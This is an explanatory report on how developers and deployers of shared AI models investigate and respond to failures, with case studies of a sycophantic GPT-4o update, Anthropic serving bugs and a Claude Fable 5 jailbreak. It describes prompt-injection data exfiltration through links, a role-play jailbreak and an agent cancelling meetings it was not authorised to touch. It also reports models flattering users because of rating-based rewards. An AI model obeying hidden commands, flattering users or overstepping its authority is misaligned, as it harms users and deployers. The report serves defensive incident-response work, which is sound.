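# How developers and deployers of shared AI models respond to newly discovered failures

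## How one model comes to serve many products

Large AI models are expensive to train and cheap to rent out, so a few organisations train them and many others build products on them. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and controls its updates and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. European Union law calls this organisation the provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own product or operations, such as a bank that runs its customer-service assistant on one. A shared model is one model, or a set of close variants, used by many deployers. If it misbehaves, all of their products may misbehave too, and somebody has to find out which ones do and how much it matters.

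In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. They observed that almost every leading language system of the time was adapted from one of a few such models. Any improvement or defect in a base model could therefore carry over to all the systems built on it.

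*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. OpenAI (2025) said that 4 million software developers had built with its technology. Neither figure is a count of products, because a large customer may run dozens of applications on one account, and many of those 4 million developers will have built something once and abandoned it. Still, a failure in a leading model concerns thousands of organisations.

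Many deployers never deal with the developer directly. They go through an intermediary, typically a cloud platform that resells access to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude this way. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

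### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes in an online furniture shop's chat window that a table arrived scratched and asks for a refund.

The shop's application receives the message and adds the earlier part of the conversation and a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the customer does not normally see (for example, to discuss only orders and deliveries and never promise compensation). In a step called retrieval, the application searches the shop's records for relevant text, here the order and the returns policy, and pastes what it finds into the request. It also lists the tools available to the model, such as a function that issues refunds. To use a tool, the model writes out a call, which the shop's software carries out or refuses.

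The shop's software now sends the whole bundle to the model. If the shop buys access through a cloud platform, the platform checks the account, meters the usage and directs the bundle to servers that run the model. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, may screen the bundle before the model processes it and the answer before the shop receives it. The model produces its answer a fragment of a word at a time. If that answer is a call for the refund tool, the shop's software runs the tool, appends the result and sends everything to the model again before showing the customer a one-sentence reply.

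| Layer | Who usually controls it | A change that can alter the product's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Message and saved preferences | The user | A different wording |
| System prompt and application code | The deployer | One added line about the length of answers |
| Retrieval and tools | The deployer, though outsiders may write the documents | A new data source or a new permission |
| Access route | The intermediary, or the developer if the deployer buys direct | New routing, or an extra content filter |
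| Safety classifiers | The developer, sometimes the intermediary | A stricter or looser threshold |
| Serving software and hardware | Whoever runs the model | Compression of the weights, or new code for choosing words |
| Weights | The developer | A model update |

Each party sees little beyond the parts of the system it controls. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that typically nobody can observe all the components and how they interact. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a reply to match. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report on file, and it would be hard to say which component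 went wrong. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how common such chains are.

Changes to the software around a model can make the model seem worse. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that the model had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for an hour. A new line in the system prompt capped the length of answers, which lowered two models' scores by 3% each on one evaluation. Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software calls the models, was unaffected, so deployers that called the models directly had nothing to repair. The changes did reach Anthropic's toolkit for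 agents, so deployers that had built on it had reason to worry.

### What counts as a failure

A failure is model behaviour outside what the developer intended or stated, whether or not an attacker caused it. This is close to the definition of a "flaw" in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). It is broader than a security vulnerability, which usually means a weakness that somebody can exploit. For example, a model that serves one group worse than another can fail without having such a weakness.

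Not every wrong answer is a failure that needs a response. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and a report of one missed email is of little use. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is more useful. Some outputs are so bad that a single instance calls for a response. Whether a given incident needs one has to be judged case by case.

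Five kinds of failure come up repeatedly. The most familiar is the jailbreak, in which a user gets around a model's safeguards. For example, a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous substance, but complies when the user asks again and presents the request as a scene for a novel.

In the second kind, usually called prompt injection, the user does nothing wrong. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in a web page or an email. Researchers at Aim Labs found such a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a company's emails, files and chats. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, an attacker could manipulate how Copilot interpreted text and make it expose information it should have protected, and Microsoft rated the problem critical.

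Updates also cause failures. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not intended this behavior and had begun withdrawing the update on 28 April.

A bug in how a model is served can look to outsiders like a bad update, even though the weights have not changed. In August 2025, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers that bug and two others from the same weeks.

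The last kind occurs in agents, systems in which a model takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. An agent instructed to find a free hour in a calendar might cancel somebody's meeting to create one. No attacker is involved, and each step may look helpful, but nobody authorized the agent to cancel meetings. Anthropic warned investors that autonomy can have unintended results and pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

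These categories overlap in practice. A hidden instruction can push an agent beyond its authority, and an update can weaken a safeguard.

### Why the consequences differ

Two products that run the same weights have the same tendencies. If a certain phrasing in a document gets the model to obey a stranger in one product, it will tend to do so in the other. The consequences depend on the rest of each product.

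The same model failure can do much more harm in one product than in another. For example, a drafting assistant and an email agent might run on the same model. The drafting assistant has no tools. It turns a user's pasted notes into a letter, and the user decides what to do with it. The email agent reads an inbox and can send messages on its own. An attacker writes a text with a hidden command to collect recent invoices and send them to an outside address, and the model follows it in both products. In the drafting assistant, the command can at most spoil a draft. The assistant can't send anything and has no invoices unless the user pasted them in, and a person will probably notice a strange paragraph. The email agent has access to the invoices and can send them, and the attacker can deliver the command simply by emailing the inbox, so the company using the agent loses its data.

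Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, lists three things that together make the second product dangerous: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. He had seen this type of attack in a dozen products before Copilot. In these attacks, the model puts private data into the address of a web link, and clicking the link sends the data to the attacker's server. A drafting assistant with no tools may therefore still leak data if it displays live links, which its designers may not have thought of as a tool.

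Whether the email agent is the riskier product depends on the failure. A jailbreak may be more serious in a drafting assistant that is open to the public, because any stranger can use it to produce forbidden text, while the agent may serve only a firm's own staff. Ranking products by general riskiness is therefore a poor way to decide who should act first on a particular failure.

A deployer's exposure to a failure sometimes depends on where it bought the model. One of the three bugs that Anthropic described sent requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The harm was also more concentrated than these percentages suggest, because once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

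### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or an intermediary operates, and deployers send requests to it. The operator can therefore change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its GPT-4o update without asking users to install anything. Operators can also fix hosted products this way. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported that Microsoft had fixed the Copilot weakness without customers having to do anything.

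Central repair can be slow. Anthropic deployed its correction for the misrouted requests on 4 September 2025, but the rollout took until 16 September on its own platform and Google's, and until 18 September on Amazon's.

Central control also creates problems for deployers. Cattell and colleagues note that users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the operator has fixed it. A deployer checking whether last month's failure affected its customers may find that the model it needs to test is gone. The operator can also withdraw a model entirely. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, recalled an order to Anthropic in the summer of 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models.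 He said Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone, and that teams without a substitute "had to scramble".

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download and run them. The developer can release a corrected version and urge people to adopt it, but it cannot recall the copies already in use and may not know who holds them. Deployers may also have compressed their copies or trained them further, so that a finding about the original no longer fully applies. However, a deployer with its own copy can keep the faulty version for tests and examine the weights directly. Neumann and Singh caution that a deployer that uses an open-weight model through another company's service may still be unable to see what that company has added around the model. Such a service restores some central control, since the host can replace the model,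 but only for its own customers.

### Two halves of a response

Responding to a failure in a shared model involves two kinds of work. The developer produces a generic analysis, which describes what is true of the failure across all uses: what happens, under which conditions, how often, in which versions, and what reduces it. A deployer carries out a use-specific evaluation to determine whether the failure affects its own system and how badly.

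A generic analysis of the hidden command would establish which kinds of text the model obeys, how often it obeys them, whether the previous version did the same, and whether a warning in the system prompt helps. The maker of the email agent would then ask whether strangers' text reaches the model in its product, what the agent could do on a stranger's orders, and whether anyone would notice in time. The maker of the drafting assistant would ask the same questions and might finish in an afternoon. It would be wasteful for thousands of deployers to repeat the generic analysis, and most could not do it anyway because they have neither the model's weights nor its older versions. The developer cannot do the product-specific analysis for them. Who is legally required to do each analysis is a separate question, and those duties are less clearly divided.

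The developer understands the model but doesn't know how it will be used, while the deployer knows only its own use. Bommasani and colleagues found it easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about that of a foundation model with unknown uses, so the deployer is better placed to judge that impact. But Neumann and Singh point out that a deployer who tests only the finished product may learn that something went wrong without learning why. Tests of the model alone miss effects that appear only when it is combined with other components.

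Anthropic ran into both problems in 2025, with a model it had built and largely served itself. Its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users saw different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and their complaints did not point to a single cause. The company says that specific examples from users and patterns across different kinds of use helped it isolate the bugs.

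## What the developer's generic analysis must establish

A developer has to turn complaints about its model into findings that thousands of deployers can use. Developers largely decide for themselves how much of this work to publish. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem that it does not usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. The decisions that deployers have to make with a generic analysis are therefore the best guide to what it should contain.

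### Reproducing the failure and finding its triggers

The developer first has to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions. With ordinary software, repeating the same steps is often enough, but a language model usually picks each word or part of a word at random from likely candidates, so the same request can fail once and then succeed ten times in a row. The developer therefore has to repeat the request many times, with the model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings (which control the randomness) from the original report.

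Small differences between the developer's setup and its customers' can hide a failure. When Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code in 2026, staff at first could not reproduce the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic attributes this difficulty to an internal-only experiment and a change to how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

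Deployers use the developer's attempt to reproduce a failure when deciding whether a report is worth their staff's time. If the developer could not reproduce the failure, deployers need to know how many times it tried, because a failure that occurs in one request out of ten has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 attempts.

The developer must next establish the trigger conditions, which are the inputs, settings or tools that must be present for the failure to occur. In the case of the email agent that obeyed a hidden command, the developer might find that the model obeys such commands in web pages and emails but not in spreadsheets, and only when it has at least one tool. A deployer whose product reads only spreadsheets could then stop investigating, or at least move on to more urgent work.

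To find the triggers, the developer changes one element at a time and repeats the test. This can miss a failure that needs two conditions at once, so the developer should also test likely combinations. The analysis should distinguish conditions under which the developer saw no failure from conditions it never tried. Otherwise, deployers working under untested conditions may wrongly conclude that they are safe.

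### How often it happens

A failure rate means little unless the reader knows which requests were counted. "Three failures in 1,000 requests" could refer to requests designed to provoke the failure, requests that happened to contain the trigger, or a random sample of customer traffic. A deployer that mistakes the failure rate on requests designed to provoke the failure for the rate in customer traffic may overestimate its problem a hundredfold.

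The rate also needs a confidence interval, because the 1,000 requests are a sample. For 3 failures in 1,000 independent trials, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 0.9%. A deployer with 200,000 comparable requests a day should therefore expect between 200 and 1,800 failures a day. If no failures appear in *n* trials, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 1,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with a rate of 0.3%.

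Agents make many requests per task, so even a low failure rate per request can affect many tasks. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a task of 100 requests has a 26% chance of at least one failure. If failures cluster within tasks at the same average rate, fewer tasks are affected but each has more failures, so the developer should report any clustering it finds.

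A deployer can use these numbers to decide whether to tolerate the failure, have a person check the outputs, or switch the feature off. A low rate alone is not enough reason to tolerate the failure if a single instance can send a customer's invoices to a stranger.

### Where it happens, why, and whether other models share it

The analysis should list the affected versions, platforms and settings, with dates, and those the developer tested and found unaffected. A deployer needs this list to decide whether to switch to another version or supplier route, and which past conversations to search for customers the failure may have harmed.

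The developer should then find the cause or say that it has not found one. Knowing the cause helps deployers decide how long to keep their precautions. Correcting a faulty server setting may end the problem, but if training caused the failure, the next model may have it too, and so may copies that deployers have trained further. Without a known cause, deployers have less reason to trust that an apparent improvement will last.

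Testing earlier versions and rival models for the same failure shows whether reverting or changing supplier would help. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, so a deployer that switches in a hurry may pay for the move and still have the problem. Developers can test rivals' models through public access, but they have a commercial interest in the results, so they should publish their method along with the scores.

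### What reduces it, and how to check

For each mitigation, the developer should report the failure rate before and after, and the effect on ordinary work. It is easy to test that effect too little. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt capping the length of its answers, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained. These revealed a loss of quality, and it removed the line four days after release. A deployer would want to know about such a loss before copying the line into its own product as an interim measure.

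Finally, the developer should supply tests that deployers can run themselves. Each test should include the prompts, the settings, the number of repetitions, a rule for scoring the answers, and the expected results for faulty and repaired versions. Without the expected results, a deployer that sees no failures can't tell whether its product is safe, because the test may be unable to detect the failure. Deployers need these tests to decide when to lift an interim measure. The tests also reduce how much deployers have to rely on trusting the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints, and that one user who welcomed its postmortem still expressed distrust.

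A test for a jailbreak can also show people how to carry it out. When it does, the developer can replace the dangerous request with a harmless one or share the test only with deployers whose identity it has verified.

### What the reporting forms leave out

The best-developed templates for describing AI failures are designed for the people who report them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a standard AI Flaw Report. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, a report names the system, gives times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it violates and adds tags that help set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, they also recommend statistics on how often relevant prompts produce bad outputs. A good report would give the developer a head start on reproducing the flaw, identifying its triggers and estimating its rate.

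In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts before building their own form. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the access channel, such as a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the existing forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to free text.

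FLARE-AI can send one flaw report to several organisations. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, but statistics and steps to reproduce the flaw are optional. This is a reasonable compromise for outside reporters, who want short forms and might not fill in long ones. A developer's own analysis should include both, because the developer has logs, weights and older versions, and is paid by the deployers who need the answers.

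The sample report that accompanies FLARE-AI describes how somebody extracted part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, but names GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system. It gives the flaw's prevalence as "uncommon". OpenAI's security staff could clear this up with a few questions, but a deployer could not tell from the report whether its own model was affected or how many failures to expect.

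The forms are also a poor source of information about causes. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted doubted that a reporter could know whether training data, user feedback or a system prompt had produced a flaw, especially in a closed system. The survey's list of possible fields includes mitigations that somebody has taken or recommends, but not their measured effects or side effects. Neither form is designed to give a deployer a list of unaffected versions, the repair status on each platform, or a test with expected results. Deployers of a shared model are exposed to flaws that spread through fine-tuning, API dependencies or shared training data, but FLARE-AI's designers left such flaws to future work.

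### OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update

OpenAI's published account of its flattering GPT-4o update explains well how the failure got past pre-release checks, but it includes much less of what a deployer would need.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

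Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experts and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. The automated results looked good, and the users liked the model. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but this failure arose in ordinary use. The A/B test was a weak check on sycophancy because people often like being flattered.

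OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have made the model more sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, which is the closest it comes to identifying a trigger condition.

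The account gives no failure rate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter notice from the same week, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but that figure is not a failure rate. OpenAI claimed that the stopgap removed much of the harm, but it did not say how far the flattery fell and published no test with the account.

API customers got even less information, because OpenAI's account discusses only ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reported that one API option, "chatgpt-4o-latest", always pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. A deployer that used it presumably received the flattering version and then the older one without changing anything. Willison noted that ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o, so other deployers may have had a different model under almost the same name. The maker of a counselling app could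 not tell from OpenAI's account whether to check its conversations from those days.

OpenAI conceded that it had communicated badly. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to list known limitations with future updates. Those lists may be incomplete, since OpenAI had previously said, according to The Decoder, that it lacked research methods for tracking and communicating subtle changes in its models at scale.

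### Anthropic's account of three serving bugs

Anthropic's account of September 2025 is more useful to deployers, mainly because it separates the bugs by model, date and platform.

| | Routing bug | Character bug | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Characters that did not belong appeared in answers | The likeliest next word fragment sometimes dropped out |
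| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon's and Google's platforms | At most 0.18% and 0.0004% | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Correction | From 4 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

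A deployer that bought Claude only through Amazon could use this table to rule out two of the bugs and estimate its exposure to the third. One that bought directly from Anthropic and used Opus 4.1 could limit its search to answers from 25 to 28 August, when the character bug affected that model.

The routing bug's measured reach also depends on whether one counts requests or users. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of the Claude Code users who were active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The second number is more useful to a deployer worried about annoyed customers. Neither number shows how much damage the bug did, because Anthropic did not measure how much worse the misrouted answers were.

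Anthropic was slow to detect the problem, partly because the first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. It didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 29 August, a change in how it distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The change was routine, so engineers didn't immediately connect it with the jump in complaints that followed. The company says it had relied too heavily on evaluations whose scores vary enough by chance to hide a real decline, and that it had no clear way to link complaints to particular changes.

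The compiler bug was the hardest to pin down. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that one type of server occasionally dropped the most probable word fragment, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable fragments quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together). The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. Deployers do not control batch sizes, so even an exact description of this trigger would not have helped them avoid it.

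Anthropic said that it could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and had reversed the change there as a precaution. This disclosure is more useful to a deployer than silence or a confident guess. Anthropic also disclosed that the repair may slightly change which candidate words the model chooses from, so some users might benefit from adjusting a sampling setting called top-p.

Customers had already received a rougher version in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. On 9 September, the notice said that a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had suffered from the routing bug and that the incident was over, although the correction was still rolling out. It also listed Sonnet 4 as affected by what appears to be the compiler bug, an effect the full account later treated as unconfirmed. Early notices will often contain such errors, but waiting for certainty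 would leave deployers with no information in the meantime. A developer can limit the damage by dating each finding, marking it as confirmed or suspected, and pointing out what has changed since the last version.

### The goblins of 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI published a more thorough investigation of a much less serious failure. Its models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select.

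OpenAI first compared model versions and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and had risen again with GPT-5.4. The company then looked for a trigger and found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of the traffic.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared the scores of answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward for sounding nerdy gave higher scores to answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI then tracked the habit through training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it, and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in each. The model had learned the habit in one setting and carried it into others. A deployer that didn't use the Nerdy personality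 might have wrongly concluded from the first finding alone that it was safe.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model still had the habit, so the company added an instruction against it to Codex, its programming tool. It also published a command for removing the instruction, which lets users compare Codex's behaviour with and without it. OpenAI gave no measurement of how well the instruction worked and did not mention deployers that call GPT-5.5 directly and might want a similar instruction. Even this account, which covers versions, triggers and cause in some detail, is written mainly for people interested in OpenAI's own products. Mentions of goblins are also easy to count with a word search, while recognising flattery or a subtly wrong answer takes judgement.

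### What the developer cannot supply

Even a complete generic analysis cannot establish whether the trigger occurs in a deployer's product, how much harm a failure would do there, or whether the deployer's checks would catch it. A developer can be surprised even by how people use its own products. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its work. The developer can offer conditional advice, for example that any product in which the model reads strangers' emails and can send messages should require a person's approval until the repair is complete.

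In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, anticipated much of the developer's role. They adapted incident response from cybersecurity to catastrophic risks from AI models already in use. They divided the developer's work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and listed five kinds of correction: restricting certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. OpenAI responded to the sycophantic update with a quick stopgap, then returned to the previous version. This response fits the framework well, although the failure was much milder than those it was meant for.

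They also recognised that a correction can do harm. If a developer shuts down a model or limits the length of its inputs, products built on it may break, and in some industries people could die as a result. They therefore wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with deployers in advance, such as an older model, conventional software or human operators, and to include the right to make corrections in their contracts. In one of their scenarios, a developer limits hourly requests for all customers except pre-approved safety-critical ones, such as emergency services.

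This plan depends on the developer knowing who those customers are. O'Brien and colleagues noted that paying customers are easier to identify than people who use products built on the model, and that reaching those users might require identity checks and data sharing. An emergency service that gets its software from a small supplier, which buys the model through a cloud platform, could easily be missing from the list. The framework also covers only models to which the developer controls access, so it leaves out open-weight models.

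## Rating how severe a failure is

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models from every customer because of a jailbreak. Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity at the time, but two scales appeared within five months. Both rate a jailbreak by what an attacker gains from it, which can differ greatly from what a particular deployer stands to lose.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

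Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use and came with safety classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on such safeguards in the month before the release.

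Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past these safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of the researchers' report and placed export controls on both models on Friday, 12 June. The order took effect immediately and required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

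On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform and apps the next day. Anthropic promised customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that it would restore access as quickly as possible.

Even a deployer that used Fable 5 to summarise contracts lost access to it for at least 19 days because of a weakness in cybersecurity safeguards. The model had been out for only three days when the order came, so few products can have depended heavily on it.

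Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, though this rate may not hold for variations on it. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this, so the maker of a programming assistant could not estimate how much of its traffic would go to the older model.

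### How serious was the jailbreak?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The paper attributes the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. In its own account, Anthropic names only Amazon and does not mention any such failure to act. CNAS adds that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

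The government and Anthropic described the evidence differently. CNAS quotes Anthropic as calling the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a trustworthy partner can report a minor jailbreak. The partner's reputation doesn't establish what an attacker could do with it.

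Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government, Amazon and others, and tested whether other models could do the same things. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names in connection with the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

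This conclusion depends on how Anthropic had set its classifiers. Many cybersecurity requests are useful to both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

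The comparison with other models is good evidence that the Amazon researchers' results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and did not state how many attempts each model needed. The tests also cover only the vulnerabilities in the report, and somebody with more time might have used the same technique to look for harder ones. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic is an interested party, and this report of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic.

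The government had reason to be cautious on 12 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If the safeguards had failed broadly, the public would have had access to those abilities. But a ban based on nationality was a poor response, because the jailbreak would have worked just as well for an American.

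If Anthropic's tests are right, its repair also shows how little the jailbreak mattered. The new classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so a persistent user may get much the same help from that model.

Governments and developers cannot treat every jailbreak as an emergency, because researchers find them too often. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its defences had produced no universal jailbreaks. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed an automated method for finding jailbreaks from a model's responses alone. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5, getting it to work in single exchanges within hours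 and in longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not specify how broad the Fable 5 jailbreak was, and Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one.

### Cyber Jailbreak Severity

Anthropic is developing a rating scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It outlined the scale when it announced Fable 5's return, and published a fuller draft once the model was back. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

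An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
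| Ease of weaponization | How much work lies between knowing the technique and having a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain depends on how much the output helps somebody who already knows cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at prompting language models. A jailbreak can therefore help experts enormously but take great prompting skill to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can pick out the two real ones, the attacker still has to supply most of the expertise.

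If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score gives a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output dangerous enough to require a response, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; a weakness that developers cannot mitigate soon; and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with other known problems.

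The ban on lowering the level is sensible if the developer rates its own model. A company that faces bad publicity, or the loss of a product for three weeks, has a strong incentive to argue that the formula's rating is too high. The company can still influence the result through the scores on the axes, particularly capability gain, where the assessor has to choose which other tools to use for comparison.

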